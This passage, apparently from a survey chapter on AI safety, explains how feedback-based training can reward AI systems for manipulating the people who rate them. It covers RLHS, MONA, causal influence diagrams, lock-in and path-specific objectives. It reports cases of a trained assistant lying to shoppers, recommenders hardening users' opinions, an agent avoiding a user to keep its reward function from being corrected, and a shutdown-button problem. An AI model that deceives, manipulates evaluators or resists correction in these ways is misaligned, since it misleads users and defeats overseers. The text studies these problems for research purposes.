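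Training Llama-2-7B on ratings given straight after the conversation brought its average satisfaction score to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the true benefit fell to −0.71. In one conversation, the assistant told a customer that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did. Training on ratings given after a simulated purchase produced a satisfaction score of 0.41 and a true benefit of 0.18. When Llama-2-7B itself simulated the outcomes, the true benefit was still 0.12.

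Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Participants received a requirement, questioned the assistant and decided whether to buy. They rated the assistant after deciding, and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep the product or return it.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
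|---|---:|---:|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only immediate ratings could miss the problem, because people were about equally satisfied with the two assistants until they saw what they had bought (first row).

Hindsight helps only with outcomes that the evaluator sees. In a case that Liang and colleagues report as a failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one at $950 and one at $770, but the assistant trained with hindsight told him that only the $950 model did, so he bought it. The simulation showed him how his purchase turned out but nothing about the $770 model, so nothing prompted him to lower his rating. The researchers also trained a version that revealed every product's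 features, but real people rarely learn that much about the options they didn't choose.

### Judging too early or too late

MONA excludes outcomes from the judgement because a system can manipulate them, while RLHS includes them because a system can manipulate predictions of them. Discussing RLHS, Farquhar and colleagues describe sycophancy as a single-step hack and agree that hindsight feedback addresses it, but argue that such feedback encourages multi-step hacks. Their evidence is the loan experiment in which the fixed model's decisions served as approval. They would keep judging by foresight and rely on better oversight to catch problems within a step.

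The shopping and loan experiments differ in how well the measured outcome reflects what people want. A shopper who gets the right television at a low price has what she asked for, so rewarding that outcome is reasonable. In the loan task, the rewarded decision depended on nationality, which the designers did not want the model to use. With better hindsight, the evaluator would only have seen more accurately that discrimination scored well.

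Liang and colleagues assume that the shopper's preferences stay the same. If she needed 8K resolution before the conversation, she still needs it afterwards, so she lowers her rating when she learns that the screen lacks it. Hindsight corrects her beliefs about the product. But if three months of soothing have changed Alice's standards, showing her poor blood test results may not change her rating, because she may accurately report that she no longer minds.

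Carroll and colleagues analyse this case as the *final-reward* objective, which scores every step by the evaluator's cognitive state at the end:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The argument for judging an interaction by the person's final views is that people usually understand their experiences better in retrospect. But the system may have produced that final state, $\theta_H$. Judging by the views the system left him with, Bob gives even the first piece of conspiracy content 100, compared with 10 for doing nothing. Influencing him therefore yields more reward than doing nothing at a horizon of one step instead of three. Carroll and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF resembles this objective, because raters compare answers after reading them.

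The corresponding *myopic* objective scores each step separately by the cognitive state in which it begins, $R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. It protects Bob but misses harm that builds up slowly. Suppose each of the assistant's replies is slightly more indulgent than the one before. A dietitian who sees only tonight's reply might reasonably approve of it as kind, and might do the same on each of the next ninety evenings. Alice's resolve could then weaken even though training would not have rewarded a plan to wear it down.

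A developer could show Alice, in January, a simulation of how April might turn out. She would see the fast food, the blood test results and her own contentment, and could reject that outcome before the assistant had changed her. The developer would have to predict how the assistant would behave for three months and how Alice would respond. Farquhar and colleagues place approval based on simulations of the system's own behaviour near the unsafe end of their ranking, because training can then reward long plans that merely look good in the simulation. Alice would also be judging April by her January standards, so she might reject a more relaxed diet that her new doctor would later give her good reasons to accept.

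## Finding incentives to influence people with causal diagrams

The examples of Bob and the clickbait reader used invented scores to work out whether a system would gain by changing the person. Developers rarely have such scores before training. Causal influence diagrams let them start with the simpler question of whether the system's action can affect its reward through the person's preferences. If there is no such path, the system can't get more reward by changing those preferences, whatever the scores are.

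### Nodes and arrows

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable may directly affect another. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a house alarm. Arrows run from burglar and earthquake to alarm, because a burglar or a small earthquake can set it off, and from alarm to call, because the alarm can prompt a call from the security company. The arrows describe what would happen if someone changed a variable from outside. Setting off the alarm by hand may lead to a call, but it won't bring a burglar to the house.

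An arrow from X to Y means only that X may affect Y directly. Leaving the arrow out is the stronger assumption, because it rules out any direct effect.

A causal influence diagram adds to the graph a decision node, which represents the system's action, and a utility node, which represents what the system tries to maximise. The other variables are chance nodes. An arrow into a decision node shows what information the system has when it acts. In another of the paper's examples, an app recommends how many calories to eat, with the user's fitness as the utility. The best recommendation depends on how active the user is, but the app has only a step count, so the arrow into the decision node comes from the step count.

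The diagram contains no numbers. To calculate an expected reward, a developer would also need to know how likely each outcome is given its causes. The method is still useful because some conclusions hold whatever the numbers are.

### The instrumental control incentive

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, analyse a recommender that earns reward for clicks. It chooses posts using a model of the user's original opinions, and the posts can affect clicks in two ways:

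$$\text{posts} \to \text{clicks} \qquad\qquad \text{posts} \to \text{later opinions} \to \text{clicks}$$

In the first route, the recommender shows posts that suit the user's interests, as the designers want. The second route rewards the recommender for changing the user. For example, an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so posts that stir strong emotions could raise the click rate.

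An *instrumental control incentive* on a variable exists when the system's influence on that variable makes a difference to its reward. To isolate that influence, the definition holds the action's other effects fixed. Let $o$ be what the system observes, $U$ its total reward and $X$ the variable. $X_d$ is the value $X$ would have had if the system had taken some action $d$, and $U_{X_d}$ is the reward if $X$ took that value while everything else followed from the action the system actually chose. There is a control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

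$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid o]$$

In an invented example, a recommender picks either a calm feed or an angry one each morning. The calm feed leaves the user's opinions unchanged, and the angry feed hardens them. The user's clicks that day depend on both the feed and the opinions.

| User's opinions | Clicks on calm feed | Clicks on angry feed |
|---|---:|---:|
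| Unchanged | 4 | 2 |
| Hardened | 3 | 7 |

The calm feed gets 4 clicks and the angry feed gets 7, so the best policy is to show the angry feed. If the user saw the angry feed but had the opinions they would have had after the calm one, clicks would fall from 7 to 2. The recommender's success therefore depends on hardening the user's opinions, which means it has a control incentive on those opinions.

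Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision through the variable $X$ to the utility. If no path leads from the decision to $X$, a different decision would not change $X$, and if no path leads from $X$ to the utility, changing $X$ would not change the utility. In both cases the two sides of the formula are equal, so there is no incentive. Conversely, they show that any diagram with such a path is compatible with some set of numbers that produces the incentive.

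The path must begin at the decision. The 2019 paper's intervention incentive required only a path from the variable to the utility. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) objects that, under that definition, a chess program would always have an incentive concerning its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to cause it. Similarly, the user's original opinions affect clicks, but the recommender chooses its posts too late to change those opinions.

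### Rewarding predicted clicks

To remove the path through later opinions, Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user's original preferences predicts. The posts may still change the user's opinions, but those opinions no longer affect the reward:

$$\text{posts} \to \text{predicted clicks} \leftarrow \text{model of original preferences}$$

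In the invented example, the model predicts 4 clicks for the calm feed and 2 for the angry one, so the recommender shows the calm feed. The recommender still has a control incentive on predicted clicks, and it can raise them by finding posts the user would like.

The remedy depends on where the model's training data come from. If the data come from people who have already read weeks of angry posts, the model will predict the clicks of people with hardened opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the recommender offered that post on its own.

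For an assistant, the equivalent is a reward model trained on Alice's January comparisons. As long as the developers leave that model unchanged, soothing Alice can't raise the score it gives to a soothing reply. If they retrain it on her April comparisons, the path returns for any system whose reward also counts later steps. The system's replies change Alice, her new comparisons change the reward model, and the reward model sets the system's later rewards.

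### Judging the future by the present reward function

The same idea appears in work on systems that can rewrite their own reward program. Jürgen Schmidhuber faced this problem in 2007 while designing agents that could change any part of their own code. His solution was to have the agent judge its plans by the reward function it has now. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues call this *current-reward-function optimisation*. If $R_t$ is the reward function in place at step $t$, an agent planning at step $k$ replaces the first sum below with the second:

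$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R_t(s_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R_k(s_t)$$

Rewriting the program to give higher future scores no longer improves the agent's current evaluation of the future. But the agent's goal can still change between steps, and its behaviour depends on whether it plans for that change.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward program mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also change the program by stepping on certain squares.

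| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| By whichever reward function is in place at each later step | Sets the program to reward both objects and collects both |
| By the current function, allowing for its own later change of goal | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| By the current function, as if its goal would never change | Neither avoids the user nor alters the program, and gathers diamonds |

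The agent that avoids the user has an incentive to preserve its current goal, since a corrected version of itself would stop gathering rocks. An assistant that planned this way could have a similar incentive to keep Alice from changing her mind, if her later feedback would update its reward function. The agent that ignores the change accepts correction, but it may waste effort, for instance by moving rocks into the goal area that it later has to remove. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between the two agents depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

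Their argument assumes that the reward function is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This can be true of a program on a computer, though not always: an agent might alter its own reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. The assumption clearly fails if a person's preferences take the program's place, because people act on their preferences. Imagine that an assistant's reward depends on what Alice eats, judged by her January standards. One path remains:

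$$\text{replies} \to \text{Alice's later preferences} \to \text{what she eats} \to \text{reward}$$

Freezing the standards keeps her later preferences out of the scoring, but they still affect what she does. The assistant could get more reward by making her anxious about food, and the result might count as a success by the January standards. The recommender avoids this problem because its reward doesn't depend on the user's actual clicks. An assistant meant to help someone eat better can't as easily leave what she eats out of its reward.

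### Lock-in

A frozen preference model can also hold people to views they would have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*, a term other writers had used for the danger that advanced AI could fix a whole society's values in place. They apply it to one person dealing with one system, and analyse it with the *initial-reward* objective, which scores every step by the person's initial cognitive state, $\theta_0$, rather than the last state, $\theta_H$, which the final-reward objective uses.

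One of their examples is a therapy chatbot trained on a model of what its user, Charlie, wants at the start. If Charlie endorses unhealthy thought patterns at that point, the chatbot learns to encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them.

The objective protects Bob if he starts in his natural state, because in that state he rates conspiracy content −100. If he already believes the theories when the developers record his preferences, the best policy is to show him conspiracy content at every step. If he then lost interest by chance, the system would draw him back in, because it would still score his day by the recorded preferences.

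The system may also have to stop a person from trying new things. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot playing the cooking game Overcooked with a human partner. She cares about the team's score and likes delivering finished soups, but she comes to enjoy whatever task she does. If she carries an onion to a pot even once, she will like onions more and later choose to spend more time on them. That is a loss by her initial preferences, so the robot blocks her way to the onions, even when carrying one would increase the score. Her new taste would change her later moves and so affect the robot's reward, just as Alice's preferences affect what she eats.

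Regular updates would let the system follow legitimate changes of mind, but they would also restore the path that the frozen model removed. Counterfactual reward functions are meant to avoid this trade-off by using the preferences a person would have developed without the system.

### The reluctant poet

Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show that the initial-reward objective can also change the person whose preferences it preserves. Their character, also called Derek, has one great ambition: to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life.

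Derek wanted to be a poet when the developers recorded his preferences, so the best policy under the objective is to push him into poetry and keep encouraging him to stay. Once he has to live with the result, he scores each step at −10. Thirty such steps total −300 by his own judgement at the time, but the objective treats every one of them as what he wanted. Carroll and colleagues point out that one could construct versions of the case that leave him arbitrarily unhappy.

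If Derek's career depends only on the assistant's encouragement, the diagram has these arrows:

$$\text{encouragement} \to \text{career} \to \text{reward} \qquad\qquad \text{career} \to \text{later preferences}$$

Derek's later preferences are not on any path to the reward, so the assistant has no control incentive on them. Every optimal policy still changes them, because living as a poet changes them. The objective therefore has an influence incentive, and optimizing it moves Derek away from the preferences that the developers froze.

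One could reply that Derek accepted the risk. He wanted to be a poet whether or not it made him happy, and an assistant that refused to help would be replacing his idea of what is good for him with its own. Carroll and colleagues grant that momentary satisfaction is a limited measure of success, but they find it undesirable to keep someone constantly dissatisfied for a goal that no longer fits what he wants. Derek's acceptance of the risk defends the assistant's first push more convincingly than it defends continued encouragement once he has tried the life and wants to leave it.

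A recommender can cause the same problem just by showing clickbait. A frozen model of the trusting reader from the earlier example always scores clickbait at 7 and ordinary news at 5, so the recommender always shows clickbait. Over ten steps, the model's scores total 70. The real reader, disillusioned after the first step, gives one 7 and nine 2s, for a total of 25, but would have given ordinary news a total of 50. By the end, everyone involved would have preferred the news, but the recommender's reward no longer shows that anything has gone wrong.

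### Two kinds of incentive compared

A control incentive concerns how a system earns its reward, whereas an influence incentive concerns what happens to the person under every optimal policy. The recommender with two feeds can have either incentive without the other. In the table, the calm feed is the baseline, and the second column changes one number in the original example.

| Reward | Changed figure | Best feed | Control incentive on opinions | Influence incentive |
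|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real clicks | None | Angry | Yes | Yes |
| Predicted clicks | None | Calm | No | No |
| Predicted clicks | Angry feed gets 5 clicks with unchanged opinions | Angry | No | Yes |
| Real clicks | Angry feed gets 3 clicks with hardened opinions | Calm | Yes | No |

In the third row, the recommender shows the user angry posts only because the user already likes them, and the user's opinions harden as a side effect. The same thing happens with the clickbait recommender that has a frozen model. This is why a system can pass the path test and still change people.

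In the fourth row, hardening the user's opinions would reduce clicks, so the best policy doesn't change them. They still affect the reward, because clicks would fall from 4 to 3 if the opinions hardened while the feed stayed calm. So although the influence incentive includes side effects, it doesn't cover every control incentive. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) says that a control incentive exists if optimal policies would benefit or suffer from control over the variable. The paper separates this from intention, which concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy. A control incentive in a diagram is therefore not evidence that a trained recommender is trying to change anyone.

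Much earlier work aimed only to remove control incentives, on the assumption that accidental effects are usually milder than effects a system has an incentive to cause. This is plausible for something like a safe, which random tinkering is unlikely to open, but less so for opinions, which a feed can shift without being optimized to do so. Path-specific objectives, which count only effects along permitted causal paths, rely on the same assumption.

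### What the path test can't settle

The test is reliable only if the diagram is correct. If users who see angry feeds hold harder opinions and click more, two diagrams could explain it. In one, the feed hardens opinions, and those opinions lead to clicks. In the other, the feed leads to clicks, and reading the clicked posts hardens opinions. Only the first diagram allows a control incentive on opinions. Even assigning feeds at random might not reveal which diagram is correct, because both can produce the same averages. The company would have to measure opinions before users click, or change opinions by some means other than the feed. Everitt, Fox and colleagues likewise report in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that some incentives can't be inferred without a causal model.

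Developers usually know more about the reward than about the user, since they decide what goes into the reward. They can therefore confirm fairly easily that the user's later opinions don't directly enter a predicted-click score, but have more difficulty ruling out that those opinions enter through the data or through something the user does.

A path also shows only that an incentive is possible. If users never change their opinions, or click just as often after they do, the diagram still has the path but there is no control incentive. The test doesn't measure strength either, so a path worth one extra click a year looks the same as one worth a thousand. If the diagram is right, a developer can rule out an incentive when there is no path, but needs measurements to find out whether an existing path matters.

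This is a serious limit when the reward is a person's approval. A reply can earn a rating only by affecting what the evaluator thinks of it, so a path through her cognitive state always exists. Drawing her beliefs, mood and preferences as separate nodes would allow a more useful analysis, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can separate them completely.

### Several decisions and learned models

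The path criterion covers a single decision, but an assistant makes thousands. One way to handle this is to examine each action separately and treat the policy for later actions as given. Farquhar and colleagues analyse MONA, a method that replaces future reward with an overseer's approval, in this way. They show that ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action a control incentive on every later state and reward, while MONA limits that incentive to the state, reward and approval that immediately follow the action. If the overseer's mood is part of that immediate state, the path through mood remains.

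Treating later actions as given has a drawback, because the best action now may depend on them. Soothing Alice tonight might be worthwhile only if the assistant keeps soothing her tomorrow. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) applies an older concept, *strategic reliance*, to such cases. One decision relies on another if changing the rule for the second can make an optimal rule for the first suboptimal. Graphical tests for reliance help determine which decisions must be solved together, but they don't identify which variables a long plan would give the system reason to influence.

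*A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) covers how to obtain the diagram. It describes a causal influence diagram whose parts a developer can either specify or learn from data. For raw observations such as images, a system must first learn which variables to put in the diagram and then how they affect each other. The analysis assumes that no unobserved factor affects several of the variables, which is often false in conversations with people. For example, a new doctor whom the assistant never hears about could change both the questions Alice asks and the ratings she gives. A learned diagram might then show the doctor's influence as the assistant's.

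Researchers may also be able to learn what causal model a trained system relies on. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt that if an agent's reward stays within $\delta$ of the best possible after every local change to its environment, its choices are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything relevant to its reward. The error shrinks to zero as $\delta$ does. For almost all diagrams that meet the theorem's conditions, a perfect agent's behaviour reveals the exact causal graph.

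In principle, a developer could use this to check whether a recommender's behaviour reflects a causal path through users' opinions, instead of assuming that it does. But the theorem requires knowing how the agent responds to every local change, including changes to those opinions. Testing this on real users would mean influencing them in the way the developer wanted to prevent. A simulation avoids that, but to build one the developer must already have a causal model of how people change.

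## Rewarding only effects that do not pass through the evaluator

Even if Alice's recorded preferences are frozen, an assistant whose reward depends on what she eats can still gain by making her anxious about food. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes removing this incentive by changing how the system predicts the results of its actions. The assistant would choose each reply as if it could affect Alice's dinner but not her preferences. It could then earn reward by giving her a good recipe, but not by making her anxious.

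### Delicate state and stability

The method depends on separating the parts of the world that a system may use to earn reward from the parts it may not. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world *delicate* if it is both *subtle*, meaning developers would have trouble writing a reward for it, and *manipulable*, meaning deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. They call the rest *robust state*. For example, developers may know exactly how much they are willing to pay for the bandwidth a recommender uses, so they can put that cost in the reward.

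A person's preferences are subtle because people may disagree about which preferences are better, or may think it wrong for a company to rank them. Even with an agreed ranking, developers may not trust themselves to write it down correctly. The reward program is subtle because, if the system rewrites it, the new version might no longer apply the penalty for rewriting. The price of an asset the system trades is subtle because rewarding the system for moving that price could amount to illegal market manipulation.

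Removing a system's incentive to control something delicate makes the system safe only if that thing is also *stable*, meaning that influence not aimed at it is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. Software that makes people type a sentence before deleting their files offers similar protection, because it prevents accidental deletion but not deliberate deletion.

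They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically while others try to influence them in many directions. They accept that stability is hard to prove. Some behaviour will harm anything that can be manipulated, so the practical question is how likely a system is to behave that way without being rewarded for it.

### The objective

Let $a$ be an action the system is considering and $\bar a$ a default action. $Z_a$ is the course the delicate state would take after $a$, and $U(a, Z)$ is the total reward if the system takes $a$ while the delicate state follows the course $Z$. A path-specific objective replaces the first quantity below with the second:

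$$\mathbb{E}[U(a, Z_a)] \quad\longrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}[U(a, Z_{\bar a})]$$

The action still has its usual effects on everything else, but the calculation uses the preferences that would have resulted from the default. The system assumes it will follow its current policy in later steps.

The idea comes from Judea Pearl, who defined *path-specific effects* in 2001 as the part of a cause's effect that travels along chosen arrows in a causal graph. Strictly, the effect here is the difference $U(a, Z_{\bar a}) - U(\bar a, Z_{\bar a})$. The second term is the same for every action $a$, so leaving it out doesn't change which action is best.

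In the causal diagram, this removes the arrows into later delicate states from both the action and the robust state. Removing only the arrows from the action wouldn't be enough, because a reply might change Alice's dinner, which might then change her tastes. With no path from the action to her preferences, the system has no instrumental control incentive on them. By a theorem in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, it also can't intentionally change them, in that paper's sense of intention. The arrows out of her preferences stay, so the assistant can still fit its advice to her tastes.

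A comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) gives a numerical example of the difference. A site suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves as soon as they decline one. They have a 50 per cent chance of accepting each cat post. They have only a 40 per cent chance of accepting a first panda post, but reading it makes them certain to accept every later one. The expected clicks are as follows.

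| Posts suggested | Counting the change of opinion | With opinions unchanged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Five about cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five about pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

A recommender that maximises real clicks suggests pandas, while one with a path-specific objective suggests cats. The second gives up about half the clicks.

### The barging example

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short route, which runs along a river, and the agent can push the person into the water. Its rewards are as follows.

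| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | 1, and the episode ends | 1, and the episode ends |
| Take the short way | 0, and nothing changes | 10, and the episode ends |
| Push | 0, and the person falls in | 0, and nothing changes |

A standard agent pushes the person, takes the short way, and earns 10. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person will stay on the path whatever the agent does. On that assumption, the short way earns nothing even after a push, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1.

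In this case, a developer could penalise pushing. With a penalty of 11, the standard agent's plan would total −1, so the agent would prefer the long way. The path-specific objective produces the same behaviour without a penalty, which is useful when nobody knows how to write one.

The researchers then gave the agent a 10 per cent chance of acting at random at each step. Sometimes it pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way, since the person was already in the river. Its average reward rose to 1.43, or 0.9 after subtracting the penalty for accidental pushes. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, because refusing the short way by then would not help the person.

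It is less welcome when the delicate state is an evaluator's standards. Suppose the assistant's early replies happen to make Alice less strict about food, although nothing rewarded it for doing so. If its next calculation starts from her new standards, soothing replies will score well and training will reinforce them, so the assistant will have an incentive to exploit the change.

### Three ways to choose the default

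No one can observe the preferences Alice would have had after a different action, so developers have to estimate them. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three methods.

| Method | Preferences used in the calculation | What developers need |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Those that would develop under a trusted policy | A good simulation of the whole system |
| State baseline | Those predicted by a rule for how preferences usually change | Knowledge of how they change naturally |
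| Fixed state | Those recorded at a chosen time | A record, and little change expected |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled. For Alice, it might mean simulating three months with an assistant that only answers factual questions. A state baseline could assume that she will relax her diet at the rate typical of people her age. A fixed state would use her January preferences throughout.

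If developers use a fixed state and keep the January record of Alice, they risk lock-in. If they instead take a new record before each reply, the assistant can exploit the effects of its earlier replies on her. A policy baseline can avoid both problems if it starts in January and allows for events such as the visit to the new doctor, but it then depends on an accurate simulation of Alice.

The estimate must not depend on anything that the action affects. If developers asked Alice after each conversation what she would have wanted without the assistant, the assistant could influence her answer, and its reward would again depend on that influence.

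### The recommendation experiment

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the objective in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, which has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. A recommender earns a point whenever a user clicks on the article it chose. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and all users become more interested in the kinds of article they see. The researchers treated users' interests, but not their loyalty, as delicate because they thought a site may win loyalty with good service but should not try to change what people like.

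The recommenders were small neural networks trained for 2,000 steps, with population-based training selecting among them every ten steps. In the original simulation, this selection had made users' interests change faster. The new experiment therefore based selection on the clicks each recommender would have received if users' interests had followed the default.

The fixed-state version used each user's starting interests. The state baseline assumed that each user's favourite type of article became slightly more appealing at every step. The policy baseline simulated how interests would develop if a recommender chose articles at random.

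Over 100 random seeds, all three versions reduced the drift in users' interests compared with ordinary selection, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. Farquhar and colleagues plot this reduction but don't state its size. Accuracy stayed about the same, and the extra calculation added less than 15 per cent to training time. Context swapping, which moves recommenders between groups of users, looked effective early on but eventually led to more drift.

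Interests still changed under the path-specific objective, and even when a recommender chose every article at random, because seeing a topic always makes users in this simulation like it more. An accurate recommender speeds this up, even with no incentive to, because it repeatedly shows people the same few topics. The simulated interests are therefore manipulable but not stable, and removing the incentive to change them can't stop them from changing. Carroll and colleagues would still count this as an influence incentive if every optimal policy changed the users.

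The random recommender also makes the policy baseline harder to interpret. The baseline's "natural" interests already include the effects of a recommender, though not one optimized for clicks.

The simulation was built so that exposure increases interest, so the experiment can't show how stable real people's preferences are. It does show that the objective can weaken one cause of drift with little loss of accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues admit that they did not know what good preferences would be, so they could not say whether users ended up with better ones.

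A real site could have the same problem if the articles that most interest a user also radicalise them. A recommender that ignored the radicalising effect would still choose those articles for their immediate appeal.

### Decoupled approval as a special case

Several earlier proposals are path-specific objectives with different defaults. A frozen preference model and an agent that judges future events by its current reward function both use a fixed state as the default. Decoupled approval uses a policy baseline. Its $U$ is the evaluator's rating of a query, and its delicate state is her condition when she gives the rating. The default is the action the system actually took, which it drew from the same policy as the query but independently of it.

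If $k$ is the query and $a$ the action taken, decoupled approval therefore scores $k$ by $U(k, Z_a)$. The query gets no credit for changes that acting on it would have caused in the evaluator.

This also explains why decoupled approval fails when flattery raises only the ratings of flattery. The default is the assistant's own policy, so flattery scores higher the more often the assistant flatters. In the earlier invented example, a default policy that never flatters would remove the 0.2 threshold, because flattery would score 0 and helping would score 1 no matter how often the assistant flattered.

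Farquhar and colleagues advise against a default that depends on the policy being trained, because the usual guarantees that training will settle on a good policy then don't apply. But decoupled approval has the practical advantage that its default actually happens, so developers can collect the ratings directly. To get ratings for a default without flattery, they would need an evaluator the assistant had not flattered, or a simulation of one.

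An older proposal has a similar difficulty. In 2016 Jessica Taylor formalised an idea of Chris Olah's in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. In one of her examples, an AI has a shutdown button and four possible actions, and its reward depends on whether someone presses the button.

| Action | Button not pressed | Button pressed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Shut down | 0 | 10 |
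| Press the button, then shut down | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips, which leads a human to press the button | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | 9 | 0 |

The AI ignores its effect on the button, but its own policy determines how likely the button is to be pressed. If it always makes 10 paperclips, the button is always pressed, so shutting down would score more. But if it always shuts down, the button is never pressed, so making paperclips would score more. The only stable policy is to do each half the time. Both actions then average 5, compared with 2.5 for pressing the button and 4.5 for destroying it. The AI therefore has no reason to tamper with the button, but it decides at random whether to shut down.

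*Human Control* (2023) describes a way around this called causal indifference. The agent plans for worlds with and without a shutdown instruction, giving each a weight that its actions can't change. This is also a path-specific objective, one that blocks the path from the agent's action to the human's instruction.

### Why experiments can't always measure the effect

Randomly assigning replies to users can let a company estimate path-specific effects over a single step, but generally not over several. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) shows why with the example of AZT, a drug that can cause pneumonia. Pneumonia affects a patient's survival directly and also leads doctors to prescribe antibiotics, which affect survival too. To find AZT's effect with antibiotics held at the level the patient would have received without AZT, one would have to count the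 same patient as having pneumonia on the direct path to survival and as not having it on the path through antibiotics.

Avin and colleagues call a variable like pneumonia a *recanting witness* because the path-specific effect requires it to take one value along one path and a different value along another. They prove that if a causal graph has one, even perfect experiments on every observed variable can't in general determine the path-specific effect.

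Dinner plays this role for Alice's assistant. A reply affects what she eats, which affects the reward both directly and through her later tastes. The objective counts the direct effect but excludes the one through her tastes, so computing it requires knowing both what she would eat after this reply and what she would have eaten after the default one.

An invented example, based on the counterexample in their proof, shows why this matters. Suppose users fall into three equally common kinds, and there are two possible accounts of how they respond to encouragement and soothing.

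| Kind of user | First account: who cooks | Second account: who cooks |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only if soothed | Either way |
| B | Only if encouraged | Only if encouraged |
| C | Only if encouraged | Never |

Under both accounts, two-thirds of users cook after encouragement and one-third cook after soothing. An experiment would give the same results whichever account was true, because each user receives only one of the two replies that evening.

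Now suppose that people who cook tonight will like home cooking next week, and others won't. The assistant earns a point if a user cooks tonight and likes home cooking next week. With encouragement as the default, the path-specific score for soothing counts users who would cook after being soothed and would also have come to like home cooking after being encouraged. These are the users who would cook either way. The score is therefore 0 under the first account and one-third under the second, and no experiment can determine which is correct.

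The problem disappears if the effects add up. If cooking and liking home cooking each earned a point separately, soothing would score one-third plus two-thirds under both accounts. Avin and colleagues note that linear models generally avoid the problem. But people's habits and tastes probably don't combine linearly.

A programmer can calculate the effect in a simulation by running the same simulated user through both evenings. The difficulty is then in building the simulation. Farquhar and colleagues point out that even an inaccurate estimate removes the control incentive, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the action. With an inaccurate estimate, the system might choose worse replies, but it would not gain by changing the preferences that the estimate replaces.

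### When preferences and knowledge change together

Armstrong and Gorman argue that a system can still learn to manipulate people after developers have removed the incentive to do so. Their example is a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players. If a player loses to someone with an expensive weapon, they may overrate that weapon and buy it. The developers want to prevent this, so they have the system predict purchases as if the player's ranking of weapons had not changed.

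This works if the choice is between a cheap longsword and an equally good but flashier sword. The player learns how to use a sword in either match, so only the ranking differs. With the original ranking restored, the system predicts that the player will buy the cheap one.

The method may fail if the expensive weapon is a mace. A player who loses to a mace comes to overrate maces and also learns how to use one. These changes always occur together in the system's data, so the system can't tell which one leads to the purchase. If it attributes the purchase to the player's new skill, restoring the old ranking doesn't change its prediction, and it keeps matching new players with opponents who carry maces.

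More data may help if it includes players whose skill changed but whose ranking didn't, though such players may be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores how powerful weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. A system that relied on cases like this would treat every player like that artist.

The researchers who developed the incentive analysis replied that removing a control incentive was never meant to rule out side effects. Armstrong answered that the danger goes beyond side effects, because the system can learn to behave exactly as if it were manipulating the player.

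Something similar could happen with approval. After the assistant has soothed her for three months, Alice may have lower standards and be better at getting what she wants from it. If developers mark only her standards as delicate, and the two changes usually occur together, the system may attribute her higher ratings to her skill and continue to soothe her.

### When influence is the whole task

In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) tested path-specific objectives in two small games. In the first, a player who is strong 90 per cent of the time chooses whether to defend or retreat, and an opponent attacks anyone who retreats. The player gains 2 points for not being attacked and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. Always defending averages 2.9 points because it hides weakness, while the honest policy of defending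 only when strong averages 2.8. Once the researchers removed the effect of the player's choice on the opponent, the player learned the honest policy.

In the second game, the player knows a number and the opponent bets on it. The player can earn points only by influencing the bet. With that influence removed, every policy scored the same, so the player learned nothing. Sahbane and colleagues conclude that the method prevents an agent from teaching or persuading people as well as from deceiving them.

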